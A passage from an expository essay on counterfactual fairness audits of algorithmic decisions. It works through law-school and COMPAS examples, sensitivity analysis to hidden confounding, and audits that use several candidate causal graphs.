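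Hu and Kohler-Hausmann apply this to a study by Johann Gaebler and colleagues, who found that prosecutors charged Black and white people at similar rates when their arrest charges, prior arrests and other recorded details matched. The study took this as evidence that perceived race had a limited effect on charging. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that similar charging rates are evidence against discrimination only if prosecutors ought to treat matching records alike, even when unequal policing helped to produce them. Researchers can test what prosecutors infer from a file, but how prosecutors should respond to it is a value judgement.

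The experiment is easier to run on software because the auditor can change the name and leave the rest of the input alone. But the law school's score does not use names, so the school would pass the test regardless of what had affected the applicant's grades beforehand.

### Listing what would change

Kusner and colleagues also defend causal claims about attributes that nobody can manipulate. They describe changing race as a "notational shortcut" for many specific changes, each of which might be possible even if nobody could make them all together. Mossé and colleagues repeat the philosopher Naftali Weinberger's comparison with smoking. Researchers are not allowed to make people smoke, but they can still estimate its effects.

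This is a good answer to people who say that only things we can manipulate are causes, but it does not address Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection, which is about what the variable means. An auditor who uses the shortcut should be able to list the changes it stands for. For the law school, these might include a different primary school, different neighbours and different treatment by teachers. An expert could then judge whether those changes would plausibly raise grades by 0.5, instead of guessing which changes the auditor meant.

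Mossé and colleagues offer a formal way to write such a list. They put race in one model and the facts that make it up in another, more detailed model, and state how the two correspond. Modularity has to hold within each model but not between them. For example, if a bird pecks at anything red, we can say that it pecked at an object because the object was red or because it was crimson, without imagining a change from red to blue that leaves the object crimson.

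This removes the contradiction that Hu and Kohler-Hausmann found in putting race and its parts in the same graph. The auditor still has to decide what belongs on the list, which Mossé and colleagues say is partly a value judgement. They leave open whether any plausible list would give consistent effects across settings.

They also separate two questions that are easy to confuse. Suppose a child called Oona isn't allowed to watch *Game of Thrones*. One question is whether she would be allowed to if she were an adult. The other is whether she would be allowed to if society had different ideas about childhood. A counterfactual fairness audit addresses only the first kind of question, so finding no unfairness doesn't answer the second.

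### Keeping race and sex as they are

The usual counterfactual replaces one equation and keeps the person's error terms fixed. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers, 2022) formalises the opposite approach, which keeps every equation and lets the background conditions differ. In the law-school model, those conditions include the error terms.

In *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse*, Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2024) keep the person's protected attribute fixed and ask what else would have had to be different for that person to get another decision. Suppose an employer hires everybody who is either qualified or in the majority group. A minority applicant can get the job only by being qualified, whereas a majority applicant gets it regardless of qualifications.

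We can try a simple version with the law-school applicant, who has A = 0, e_G = 0.2 and e_L = 0.38. In the original model, the score G + 2L works out as

1.9A + 2.2e_G + 2e_L

The applicant scores 1.2 and needs more than 2.5. If we keep A at 0 and e_G at 0.2, the school admits them once e_L is above 1.03. If we change e_G instead, it has to be above 0.79. The same calculation for somebody in group 1 gives much lower thresholds:

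| What the school requires | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| e_L, if e_G is 0.2 | Above 1.03 | Above 0.08 |
| e_G, if e_L is 0.38 | Above 0.79 | Above −0.07 |

The auditor can conclude that people in group 0 have to exceed the model's prediction for their group by much more than people in group 1 do. The auditor has not shown that the school would have admitted this applicant had they belonged to group 1, so the result does not directly answer the question the courts asked in *Carson* and *Bostock*. Von Kügelgen and colleagues see backtracking as suited to different tasks from the usual method and do not propose it as a replacement.

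Backtracking also needs assumptions. The applicant could have been admitted with a higher e_G, a higher e_L or many combinations of the two, so the auditor needs a rule for which alternatives count. The errors still come from a fitted model, and unrecorded tutoring could distort them. Comparing the two columns of the table also assumes that an error of 0.2 means the same thing in both groups.

The auditor must also choose what counts as a person's opportunity. Bynum and colleagues compared four predictors on a sample of 5,000 people from the law-school data. When they counted the test score as part of opportunity, along with the error terms for grades and test scores, none of the predictors gave people equal opportunity. Even random guessing failed, because the groups' test scores already differed. An auditor who considers that difference acceptable can leave the test score out, and this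 value judgement can change the verdict.

### Which expert to ask

Each meaning of the counterfactual calls for different knowledge:

| What the auditor changes | What the expert has to judge | Who might know |
|---|---|---|
| The name on the file | Which fields reach the software, and whether the score responds to them | A data engineer |
| What a recruiter perceives | What else recruiters infer from the name | A social psychologist |
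| A list of life circumstances | Which of them make up group membership, which result from it, and how they affect grades | A sociologist of education |
| The background conditions, with A unchanged | What the applicant could have done differently, and how hard it would have been | A teacher |

A data engineer might be able to answer the first question but not the third, and a sociologist the third but not the first.

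None of these experts can settle the matter alone, because "discrimination" is partly a moral term. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, calls it a thick ethical concept, meaning that it both describes an action and evaluates it. She argues that a theory of discrimination needs both an account of what makes up a category such as race or sex and a moral theory of how people in it should be treated. An auditor can still put those two questions to different people. In *Bostock*, a sociologist could have told the court how closely norms about sexual orientation are tied to norms about sex, but that alone would not have settled which of the two imaginary women was the right comparison.

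## How wrong the model must be before the verdict changes

Few experts would claim that nothing unrecorded affects both grades and test scores. But an expert might well be able to judge whether a hidden cause strong enough to change an audit's result is implausible. To ask an expert this, the auditor needs to run a sensitivity analysis, violating an assumption by increasing amounts and noting when the conclusion changes.

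Kilbertus and colleagues brought this approach to counterfactual fairness in 2019. They trace it at least to Jerome Cornfield's work on smoking and lung cancer. A researcher supposes that a hidden cause of some strength affects both smoking and cancer, re-estimates the effect of smoking, and repeats this with stronger hidden causes until the effect could be zero. This doesn't require an opinion about how much confounding there actually is. An expert, who doesn't need to assess the formulas, then judges whether a hidden cause that strong is believable. If it isn't, the researcher accepts that the effect is real, to the best of anyone's knowledge.

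### Two models of the same students

Kilbertus and colleagues work with two models. Model A is the auditor's guess, with no hidden confounding. Model B has the same arrows, but its errors for grades and test scores can be correlated, and p is that correlation. They treat Model B as the truth and ask how unfair a predictor built with Model A would then be:

1. Fit Model A to the data.
2. Use it to calculate each student's errors, e_G and e_L, and train a predictor that uses only those errors. If Model A is right, this predictor is counterfactually fair.
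3. Choose a value of p and fit Model B with the correlation fixed at that value.
4. Calculate each student's errors under Model B, d_G and d_L. Switch A, keep these errors, and recompute the student's grades and test score.
5. Treat the counterfactual grades and test score as if they came from a real file. Calculate the errors with Model A's equations and feed them to the predictor.
6. Compare this score with the student's actual score, square the difference, and average over all n students.

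The result is the counterfactual unfairness, or CFU:

CFU = (1/n) Σᵢ (ŷᵢ − ŷ′ᵢ)²

where ŷᵢ is student i's score from the actual record and ŷ′ᵢ is their score from the counterfactual one.

The auditor has to choose p because the data usually cannot determine it. For example, the original law-school model has p = 0 and the tutoring model has p = 0.6, yet both fit the same records. Once the auditor fixes p, the data determine everything else in Model B.

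Let Model B be the tutoring model, in which G = 0.5A + d_G and L = 0.7A + d_L. Our applicant, whose fair score, e_G + 2e_L, was 0.96 under Model A, has d_G = 0.2 and d_L = 0.5. Switching A raises grades to 0.7 and the test score to 1.2. Model A's equations then give e_G = 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 and e_L = 1.2 − 0.4 − 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.38. The score is still 0.96, so this applicant contributes nothing to CFU, even though Model A is badly wrong about why grades and test scores are correlated.

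### Finding the worst case

With two variables, fitting Model B takes very little computing. For a given p, the best equations minimise

Σᵢ rᵢᵀ S⁻¹ rᵢ + λ‖w‖² + n log det S

Here rᵢ contains student i's two errors, S is the covariance matrix of the errors (which includes p), and w contains the coefficients in the equations. The λ term is a ridge penalty, which pulls the coefficients towards zero to reduce overfitting. For each value of p, the program alternates between two steps until w and the spread of the errors settle. It calculates the best w for the current spread, using a formula much like the one for ordinary regression, and then finds the spread for that w with a short search.

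The auditor also sets a confounding budget, p_max, the largest correlation to consider. Kilbertus and colleagues say that with two variables the worst CFU always occurs at the edge of the budget. The auditor should check both edges, because a hidden cause can raise one variable while lowering the other.

With more variables, the auditor can't set every correlation to its maximum. Suppose one hidden cause might link grades to test scores and another might link grades to references, but an expert is sure that nothing hidden links test scores to references. The first two correlations can't both be above about 0.71, because the third would then have to differ from zero. If one variable has hidden links to nine others, which have no hidden links to each other, and the nine correlations are equal, they can be at most a third.

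Kilbertus and colleagues therefore wrote a second program that searches for the worst combination. It starts from small random correlations, calculates CFU, works out which changes to the correlations would increase it fastest, makes a small change in that direction and repeats. It finds the direction by automatic differentiation, which engineers also use to train neural networks. A hyperbolic tangent function keeps every correlation within the budget.

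Kilbertus and colleagues acknowledge two weaknesses in this search. The squashing function does not guarantee that the correlations can all hold at once, so the worst case it finds might be too high. The search can also stop at a peak that isn't the highest, so the worst case it finds might be too low.

### Working backwards from an unacceptable result

An auditor can also run the analysis in reverse by choosing a CFU that would be unacceptable and finding the smallest p_max that reaches it, called the breaking point. *Sensitivity Analysis to Unobserved Confounding with Copula-based Normalizing Flows* (2025) makes the same distinction for causal effects in general, between methods that calculate the range of effects a given amount of confounding allows and methods that calculate how much confounding would explain an effect away.

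Kilbertus and colleagues would then "leave it to domain experts to judge the plausibility" of that much confounding. They were probably the first to propose dividing a fairness audit this way. In *Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding*, Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel (2023) knew of no other earlier analysis of how sensitive fairness is to unmeasured confounding.

The proposal requires a factual judgement about whether the breaking point is plausible and a value judgement about how much CFU is unacceptable. Kilbertus and colleagues blur the two somewhat by saying that deciding what counts as bad CFU also requires domain experts. They suggest one possible threshold, the CFU of a predictor that ignores the causal graph completely. In their experiments they plot CFU against p, but they neither set a threshold nor ask an expert about one.

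CFU is the average of the squared changes in people's scores, which matters when setting the tolerance. A CFU of 0.04 could mean that everyone's score changes by 0.2 points, or that 1% of people's scores change by 2 points and the rest stay the same. CFU also ignores the direction of a change, so it does not show which group is worse off.

Auditors can use the same reasoning when they find a system unfair. In one of Kareem and Çeliktaş's audits, the measure of harm from the direct effect of sex was 0.204, above their compliance limit of 0.05. They recalculated it with increasing amounts of hidden confounding, and the lower end of the estimate never fell below 0.172, so no amount they tried changed the verdict. This supports the finding of unfairness only if an expert thinks stronger confounding is implausible.

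### The law-school and staff-survey results

Kilbertus and colleagues tried the two-variable method on records of US law students, with race as the protected attribute. CFU rose noticeably as p moved away from zero, slowly between about 0.1 and 0.9, and then faster again. It was lower for negative correlations than for positive ones, a difference they describe as a feature of this dataset.

They suspected that a small misspecification caused the early jump by adding error to the counterfactuals, which would matter most when p was small. They attributed the final rise to numerical instability, since the covariance matrix is nearly singular when the correlation is near 1. In the later version in his thesis, Kilbertus keeps the warning about instability but drops the explanation of the early jump. He adds that CFU should be zero at p = 0, apart from numerical errors. This makes sense, because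 Models A and B are then the same.

The other dataset was the 2014 staff survey of the UK's National Health Service. The researchers averaged related answers, on a scale from 1 to 5, to measure how satisfied people were with their organisation, their manager and their job. They used these three measures to predict overall health, with race again as the protected attribute. Their graph had arrows from race to all three measures, from organisation to manager, and from both organisation and manager to job. The search program allowed hidden correlations between every pair of errors, and CFU again jumped, levelled off and rose slightly at the end.

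In both datasets, the fair predictor's CFU stayed below the unfairness scores of two ordinary predictors, one that used all the variables and one that left out race. Kilbertus and colleagues conclude that fair predictors remain fairer than ordinary ones even when confounding is strong. But they scored the ordinary predictors differently, using the average squared difference between each one's predictions and the fair predictor's for the same actual students, which involves no counterfactuals.

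The two measures can rank predictors in opposite orders. Suppose half of our applicants belong to each group, the errors have the variances given earlier (1 and 0.64), and Model A is correct. We can compare the school's original score with a rule that gives everybody zero:

| Predictor | Average squared distance from e_G + 2e_L | CFU |
|---|---|---|
| G + 2L | 3.25 | 3.61 |
| Zero for everybody | 3.56 | 0 |

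Giving everybody zero looks less fair by the distance measure, although it cannot treat anybody differently because of their group.

In *Fairness in Machine Learning with Causal Reasoning*, Ball (2018) scored every predictor the same way. Ball, also an author of the 2019 study, fitted a model to the law-school data and used it to generate students and their counterfactual versions. He then divided the total change in predictions by the total change in actual outcomes, so a score near 1 means a predictor reproduces all the unfairness in the data. The predictor with all the variables scored 1.007, the one without race or sex scored 0.839, the fair predictor scored 0.005, and a constant prediction scored exactly 0. This is a proper comparison, but the fair predictor's model was correct by design, so the result does not show how that predictor would perform under strong hidden confounding.

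### Why the curve should be flat

Our applicant's score did not change under the tutoring model because, given Kilbertus and colleagues' assumptions about the errors, this kind of confounding should not affect CFU. They do not point this out, but it follows from some short algebra.

Write Model B as

G = f(A) + d_G

L = g(A, G) + d_L

where the errors are jointly normal, independent of A, and have standard deviations σ_G and σ_L and correlation p. Among students with the same A and G, the average value of d_L is k·d_G, where

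k = pσ_L / σ_G

Model A has no hidden cause to account for this, so it treats k·d_G as part of the effect of grades and group membership. Its best prediction of the test score is g(A, G) + k(G − f(A)), which leaves the errors

e_G = d_G

e_L = d_L − k·d_G

Switching A in Model B doesn't change d_G or d_L, so e_G and e_L also stay the same, as does any score calculated from them. CFU is therefore zero at every value of p.

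The three equations below for the test score all fit our law-school data equally well, along with G = 0.5A + d_G:

| p | Test score | Direct effect of A | Effect of A through grades | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | L = 0.1A + 1.2G + d_L | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 0 | L = 0.4A + 0.6G + d_L | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.6 | L = 0.7A + d_L | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |

The hidden cause changes how much of A's effect goes through each of the two paths, but not the total effect. Counterfactual fairness requires that A have no effect through either path, so the predictor only has to remove the total effect.

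The proof requires Model A to be flexible enough to include the term k(G − f(A)). If Model B's equations are linear, a linear equation containing both A and G is enough. In that case the errors do not have to be normal, because least squares removes the correlated part whatever their distribution. The same argument applies to the staff survey, since that graph also has an arrow between every pair of variables.

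If the graph had no arrow from A to L, Model A could not make this adjustment and CFU could rise. But Kilbertus and colleagues note that, in a linear model without that arrow, the data would determine p, so the auditor could estimate the confounding instead of guessing it.

The proof also assumes a fit without a penalty, but Kilbertus and colleagues used a ridge penalty throughout. Fitting the same data at a different p requires different numbers in the equations, as the table shows, and the penalty pulls those numbers towards zero. It therefore affects positive and negative correlations differently, which might explain why the law-school curve is lopsided. Numerical error may also contribute. The published results do not separate these causes, but anyone with the data could set the penalty to zero and check whether the curve flattens.

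Ball's simulations support the algebra. He generated data in which a hidden variable, such as the type of school a person attended, affected four test scores and the outcome. Strong confounding made the supposedly fair predictor considerably less fair when the protected attribute influenced the hidden variable. Otherwise, the predictor became less accurate but no less fair. By contrast, Ball notes, any hidden confounding can distort ordinary causal estimates.

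### Path-specific verdicts do break

The path-specific version of the audit, which permits the path through grades, is more fragile. Kilbertus and colleagues briefly explain how to adapt their method to such cases, although they report no experiments. The predictor can use the permitted variable itself, but only the error term of the forbidden one. For our school, the predictor might be G + 2e_L.

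The auditor now changes A along the forbidden path and leaves grades alone. Under the tutoring model, this raises our applicant's test score by 0.7, from 0.5 to 1.2. Model A's equation subtracts only 0.4 for group membership, because it wrongly attributes the rest to grades. The error e_L therefore rises from 0.38 to 0.68, and the score rises from 0.96 to 1.56. Everyone's score changes by 0.6, up or down depending on their group, so CFU is 0.36.

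In general, Model A overstates the effect of grades on test scores by k. If the average gap in grades between the groups is 0.5, it subtracts 0.5k too little for group membership. The school doubles the test error, so the score changes by 2 × 0.5k = k, and

CFU = k²

To draw the whole curve, we need to know how k depends on p. The data determine the spread of Model A's errors, not Model B's. Suppose that both of Model A's errors have a standard deviation of 1 (e_L had 0.8 in the earlier example). Since e_L is what remains of d_L after removing the part related to d_G, its standard deviation is σ_L√(1 − p²). Therefore σ_L = 1/√(1 − p²), and

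k = p / √(1 − p²)

| p | k | CFU |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.3 | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.33 |
| 0.7 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| 0.9 | 2.06 | 4.26 |

This curve is very different from the published ones. It rises slowly at first, never levels off, and grows without limit as p approaches 1. It is the same for negative correlations, except that the error then benefits the other group.

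If the school will tolerate a CFU of up to 0.04, the verdict changes when hidden confounding reaches a correlation of about 0.20. An education expert would have to say whether that much confounding is plausible, and someone with the authority to do so would have to justify the 0.04 limit.

The breaking point also depends on how the school uses the test. If w is the weight on e_L and g is the average gap in grades, CFU is (wgk)². With the same tolerance of 0.04:

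| Weight on e_L | Gap in grades | Breaking point |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0 | None |

A school could therefore make its verdict more robust by relying less on the test, without learning anything new about tutoring. For the same reason, an expert can't apply an opinion about one school's breaking point to another, even if the hidden causes are the same.

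Researchers who study mediation (how much of an effect passes through a particular variable) ran into this problem earlier. *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects* (2010) reanalyses an experiment in which people saw a news story about the Ku Klux Klan that emphasised either free speech or public order. The public-order version seemed to make people less tolerant of the Klan, mostly by changing their attitudes to public order (an estimated −0.51 of a total effect of −0.54). But the experimenters had randomised the stories and not the attitudes, so people's existing ideology could have affected both their attitudes and their tolerance.

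The reanalysis uses the same measure of confounding as Kilbertus and colleagues, the correlation between two error terms. In a linear model, the effect through the mediator is zero only when this correlation equals the correlation between the mediator and the outcome within each group. In our law-school data, the within-group correlation is 0.6, which is why grades had no effect on test scores in the tutoring model.

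The same work proves that the data place no limits on the correlation or on the effect through the mediator. The data do limit the total effect, because the experimenters assigned the stories at random. Auditors who permit some paths and forbid others therefore depend much more on expert judgement about such hidden causes than auditors who forbid every path.

### Errors that this correlation leaves out

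The causal model may be unreliable even when the curve for the total effect is flat, because the algebra depends on A being independent of the errors. The earlier discussion of selection gave good reasons to doubt that independence.

Suppose that A causes only 0.3 of the 0.5 gap in grades. The other 0.2 comes from a hidden factor that is related to A and affects test scores only through grades. Model A still subtracts 0.5 from the grades of everyone in group 1. Switching A therefore changes everyone's e_G + 2e_L by 0.2, and CFU is 0.04, equal to the school's tolerance. Kusner and colleagues point out that a predictor built from such error terms should have the same distribution of scores in both groups, and that data can refute this. But comparing the groups' average scores would not show that the model is wrong here, because Model A removes the entire gap regardless of its cause.

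Schröder and colleagues centre their method on this sort of confounding. They allow the protected attribute to share hidden causes with the outcome, the mediators and the other recorded variables. Housing, family background and birthplace might all be such causes in their example of predicting prison sentences. They also drop the requirement that errors be additive. However, they study path-specific effects, whereas Kilbertus and colleagues studied the total effect.

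The correlation between the errors might differ between groups, for example if tutoring is common in one and rare in the other. *Semiparametric Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation in Linear Models* (2026) gives each treatment group its own correlation, partly for this reason. In a fairness audit, k would then depend on A, so Model A's errors would also depend on A, and even the total effect could fail the test.

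Wrong arrows also matter more when they involve the protected attribute, A. In other simulations, Ball left out the arrow from A to a test score, and CFU rose as the missing effect became stronger. Leaving out an arrow between two variables other than A made much less difference. Drawing every possible arrow worked for short chains of variables, because an unnecessary effect can be estimated as nearly zero, but with more than about five variables the small errors accumulated and unfairness became significant.

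Models A and B both assume that a student's errors would be the same in either group, which Silva showed no experiment can confirm. If the school scored students on e_G alone, and e_G had a standard deviation of 1, the average squared change in score would be 2(1 − r), where r is the correlation between a student's error in one group and their error in the other. A correlation of 0.98 instead of 1 would then produce a CFU of 0.04.

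## Auditing with several causal graphs instead of one

The sensitivity analysis that Kilbertus and colleagues proposed varies the hidden confounding but keeps the auditor's arrows fixed, and experts often disagree about the arrows. Álvarez (2026), in *Implementing Causal Perception*, simulated two credit officers who agree on everything except whether gender directly affects credit risk. They rank 300 applicants from a German credit dataset about equally well (both barely better than chance), so accuracy is no reason to prefer either one. Yet they disagree about 65 of the applicants. One approves 24% of the women and 83% of the men, while the other approves 44% of the women and 61% of the men.

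Álvarez would keep such models separate and study the disagreement. Other researchers want one result that takes every model into account. For example, *Pooling of Causal Models under Counterfactual Fairness via Causal Judgement Aggregation* (2018) merges several experts' models into a single counterfactually fair model.

### One predictor for several models

Russell, Kusner and colleagues (2017), the four researchers who invented counterfactual fairness, say experts may disagree about which arrows exist, what the hidden variables represent, and which pathways should count as unfair. In *When Worlds Collide*, they start from a list of complete causal models and train one predictor to be approximately fair in all of them.

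The first two are factual disagreements, but the third is about values, and a compromise on values can be absurd. Suppose two members of the law school's admissions board accept the original model, but only one permits A's influence through grades. The only weighted sums of G, L and A that satisfy both members exactly are multiples of L − 0.6G − 0.4A, which lowers applicants' scores for having good grades. Neither member would want that, so the board has to decide which pathways to permit before it trains anything.

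Factual disagreements also restrict the predictor. Suppose the board permits the path through grades and forbids A's direct effect on the test. One expert thinks grades affect test scores, which would make the direct effect 0.4. Another thinks tutoring explains the whole relationship between the two, which would make the direct effect 0.7. The table shows how much various scores would change if A changed from 0 to 1 along the forbidden path. The last column is for a model that neither expert proposed, in which some students concentrate on coursework at the expense of test practice. It fits the same data with a direct effect of 0.1.

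| Score | Grades affect test scores | Tutoring affects both | Coursework displaces test practice (not listed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| G + 2L − 0.8A | 0 | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| G + 2L − 1.4A | −0.6 | 0 | −1.2 |
| G + 2L − 1.1A | −0.3 | 0.3 | −0.9 |
| G + 0.67L − 0.37A | −0.1 | 0.1 | −0.3 |
| G | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two scores are each exactly fair in one expert's model, but the third, their average, is exactly fair in neither. Russell and colleagues reject averaging for this reason, and because a regulator may want to limit the worst violation in any plausible model. To be exactly fair in both models, the school would have to ignore the test. Each additional model can add constraints, and Russell and colleagues point out that eventually the only fair predictor is one that gives everybody the same score.

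They therefore allow a small difference, ε. If a model gives a single counterfactual for each person, a predictor f is approximately fair when, for everyone,

|f(x_{A←a}, a) − f(x_{A←a′}, a′)| ≤ ε

Here x_{A←a} is the person's record when A is a, and x_{A←a′} is the counterfactual record. Some models give a range of possible counterfactuals instead. For those, the difference must be at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, which is called (ε, δ)-approximate counterfactual fairness. Choosing ε and δ is a value judgement. With ε = 0.3, the school could use G + 2L − 1.1A. With ε = 0.1, it would have to give the test about a third of that weight, as in the fourth row.

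During training, the program adds a penalty for each person in each model:

max{0, |f(x_{A←a}, a) − f(x_{A←a′}, a′)| − ε}

Differences smaller than ε carry no penalty. With ε = 0.1, for example, a difference of 0.3 carries a penalty of 0.2. The program minimises the average prediction error plus λ times the sum of the models' average penalties, so a larger λ puts more weight on fairness. Russell and colleagues tried values of λ from 0.00001 to 10 billion and kept the smallest one that met the fairness condition for 95% of people in both models. Allowing the condition to fail for the other 5% is a further tolerance that somebody should have to justify.

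They tested this on two datasets, with two models for each:

- For the law-school data, one model had separate error terms for grades and test scores, and the other had a hidden trait, "knowledge", that affected both. The predictor became less accurate as the researchers reduced ε.
- The other dataset came from Broward County, Florida, where courts used a commercial risk score called COMPAS. The task was to predict which defendants would reoffend, and one model had extra arrows. Even with a small δ, the fair classifiers were clearly more accurate than a constant prediction, and they approached the accuracy of an unrestricted classifier as ε increased.

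The finished predictor doesn't need to calculate any counterfactuals, which is a practical advantage. However, Russell and colleagues checked fairness only in the causal models they had used for training, so their experiments show that a useful compromise can exist between two known models, but not what happens if both are wrong.

### When the true model is not on the list

A NeurIPS reviewer of *When Worlds Collide* (2017) asked how anyone would obtain the list of causal models. The reviewer also objected that each model had to be complete, with every equation and the distribution of every error term. Russell and colleagues replied that the models could come from experts or causal discovery algorithms. But such algorithms rarely find a unique graph, and even a unique graph doesn't supply the equations.

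The last column of the table shows what can go wrong. A school that used G + 2L − 1.1A would stay within a tolerance of 0.3 in both listed models, but the score would change by 0.9 if the unlisted model were true. The school would stay within the tolerance if the true direct effect were anywhere between 0.4 and 0.7, because the change would then lie between the two listed values. An auditor should therefore look for experts with extreme but defensible views, instead of several who nearly agree.

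Okubo (2026), in *A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls*, used simulations for social statistics to test what happens when the true causal graph is missing from the candidates. In one simulation that included the true graph, the true effect was 0.5 and four candidate graphs gave average estimates of about 0.50, 0.39, 0.20 and 0.09. The estimates within each graph were tightly clustered, so their precision did not help identify the right graph. In a larger simulation without the true graph, each wrong graph still produced tight, statistically significant results. However, the graphs disagreed with one another, which at least showed that the causal question was open.

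But comparing graphs cannot reveal a mistake that they all share. Okubo added a hidden common cause that none of the graphs included, which shifted all the estimates without the comparison showing it. The graph that was otherwise correct was off by 0.20, and none of its 95% intervals contained the true effect.

### Using a graph with some directions missing

Causal discovery algorithms often produce a partly directed graph, in which some lines have no arrowhead. Zuo, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph*, were the first to build counterfactually fair predictors from such graphs. They consider every way to fill in the missing arrowheads and sort the variables by whether the protected attribute A affects them in all versions of the graph, in none, or in only some. Their strict predictor uses only the variables that A never affects, and a relaxed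 one also uses those that A affects in only some versions.

They tried both on 100 random graphs with ten variables:

| Predictor | Average unfairness | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| All variables | 0.288 | 0.62 |
| Relaxed | 0.023 | 1.03 |
| Strict | 0 | 1.14 |
| Unaffected variables, true graph known | 0 | 1.07 |

Most of the lost accuracy came from giving up variables that A affects. Knowing the true graph would have recovered little of it.

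Zuo and colleagues also prove that the uncertain group is empty if nothing in the graph causes A. Suppose A is linked to grades and grades are linked to test scores, but A has no direct link to test scores. Since nothing causes A, the first arrow must run from A to grades. If the second ran from test scores to grades, two arrows would meet at grades, and the algorithm would have detected that pattern. So A must affect both variables. In records of 395 school students, the researchers found that sex affected only study time, going out and two measures of drinking. Leaving out these four variables raised the typical error only from 3.49 to 3.51.

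This won't help our law school, where A affects both grades and test scores, so the strict predictor would have nothing to use. It also doesn't show how much of A's effect takes a forbidden path. Zuo and colleagues assume no hidden confounders and no selection into the dataset. *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* (Chikahara, 2026) uses a less detailed graph, with arrows between clusters of variables, which is easier to estimate.

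### Auditing a classifier with hundreds of graphs

Valério and colleagues audit an existing classifier instead of building a fair one. Their experts don't have to draw a graph, only to say what it may contain:

1. The experts set restrictions. They can put variables in causal order, forbid an arrow or require one.
2. The auditor draws a random sample of the training records, with replacement, until it is as large as the original. The auditor repeats this many times, which is called bootstrapping.
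3. A causal discovery algorithm called BOSS (Best Order Score Search) finds a partly directed graph for each sample.
4. The auditor lists every way to fill in the missing arrowheads and puts all the resulting graphs into one set.
5. The auditor calculates an entropy score, which measures how much the graphs disagree.
6. For each graph, the auditor fits linear equations, calculates everyone's counterfactual record and counts how many of the classifier's decisions switch.
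7. The auditor reports the average switch rate and a 95% interval across the graphs.

For an arrow that appears in a share p of the graphs, the entropy is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

An arrow's score is 0 if it appears in all or none of the graphs, and 1 if it appears in half of them. The overall score is the average across all arrows that appear at least once. For example, if two arrows appear in all 100 graphs and a third appears in nine, the overall score is about 0.15.

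Valério and colleagues first tried this on 1,000 invented records with a protected attribute, A, and two features, X₁ and X₂. These are the positive switch rates for gradient boosting, a classifier that combines many small decision trees:

| Restriction | Graphs | Average switch rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 327 | 0.210 | 0 to 0.678 |
| A comes before X₁ and X₂ | 109 | 0.595 | 0.503 to 0.712 |
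| A, then X₁, then X₂ | 100 | 0.588 | 0.500 to 0.704 |
| No arrow from A to X₁ | 209 | 0.003 | 0 to 0.048 |

When A is placed first in the causal graph, the classifier would have accepted 59.5% of the rejected people in group 0 had they belonged to group 1. When one arrow is forbidden, the figure is almost zero. Valério and colleagues present this difference as a demonstration of how much the conclusions depend on experts' assumptions.

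The published graph counts and entropy scores help explain these numbers. The data show that A and X₁ are related but not which affects the other. With no restrictions, A affects nothing in 200 of the 327 graphs, so the switch rate in those graphs is zero. A comes first in 109 graphs, exactly a third, and a third of 0.595 is 0.198, close to the average of 0.210. That average therefore mostly combines graphs with rates near 0.6 and graphs with rates of zero, and probably very few graphs have a rate close to it.

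The result of 0.003 is odder. The 209 graphs are those of the original 327 with no arrow from A to X₁. The algorithm still had to connect the two variables because they are related, so in all 209 graphs X₁ causes A. If A were sex and X₁ were a test score, the audit would clear the classifier on the assumption that test scores determine a person's sex. An expert who forbids an arrow from sex to test scores is unlikely to mean that the arrow should be reversed.

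The expert could also put A first to prevent the reversal. Then no permitted graph could explain the relationship, because the method assumes no hidden variables. An expert who thinks a hidden common cause links A and X₁ cannot express this.

### Why the COMPAS interval is so narrow

Valério and colleagues also audited classifiers trained on the Broward County records, which they narrowed to 6,150 Black and white defendants. The classifiers did not use race as an input. The researchers required race, age and sex to come before all other variables in the causal graphs and allowed no arrows between those three, which left 352 graphs.

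| Classifier | White defendants who would switch to "will reoffend" if Black | Black defendants who would switch to "will not reoffend" if white |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting | 0.288 (0.288 to 0.288) | 0.282 (0.282 to 0.282) |
| Random forest | 0.422 (0.417 to 0.423) | 0.372 (0.367 to 0.373) |
| Logistic regression | 0.265 (0.245 to 0.291) | 0.391 (0.374 to 0.417) |

Each rate is a share of the people who originally received the opposite prediction. The endpoints of the interval for gradient boosting are equal to three decimal places.

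The graphs still differ in many arrows, but most of those differences hardly affect the result. In all 352 graphs, nothing causes race, race shares no hidden causes with anything else, and the equations are linear. The total effect of race on prior convictions is therefore roughly the gap in prior convictions between racial groups, after any adjustment for age and sex. Moving an arrow changes which variables the effect passes through but barely changes its size. In our law-school models, too, A raised test scores by 0.7 whether or not grades affected them. Gradient boosting also splits people at thresholds, so it can ignore small differences between counterfactual records, which may be why its interval is the narrowest.

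The interval therefore shows only that graphs satisfying the restrictions agree, not that the restrictions are true. If part of the gap in prior convictions comes from a hidden factor that is related to race but not caused by it, all 352 graphs would attribute that part to race, and the interval could still run from 0.288 to 0.288. The ban on arrows between race and age could also be wrong for this dataset if the Black and white defendants differ in age because of how people come to be arrested.

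The audit of the Adult census records followed a similar pattern. Without restrictions, it found little sign of discrimination, with high uncertainty. With sex, age, race and native country placed first, it found unfairness to women with high confidence. Valério and colleagues used only ten bootstrap samples here. Their graph counts for the restricted audit also cannot be right, because they report 29 different partly directed graphs but only 16 fully directed ones.

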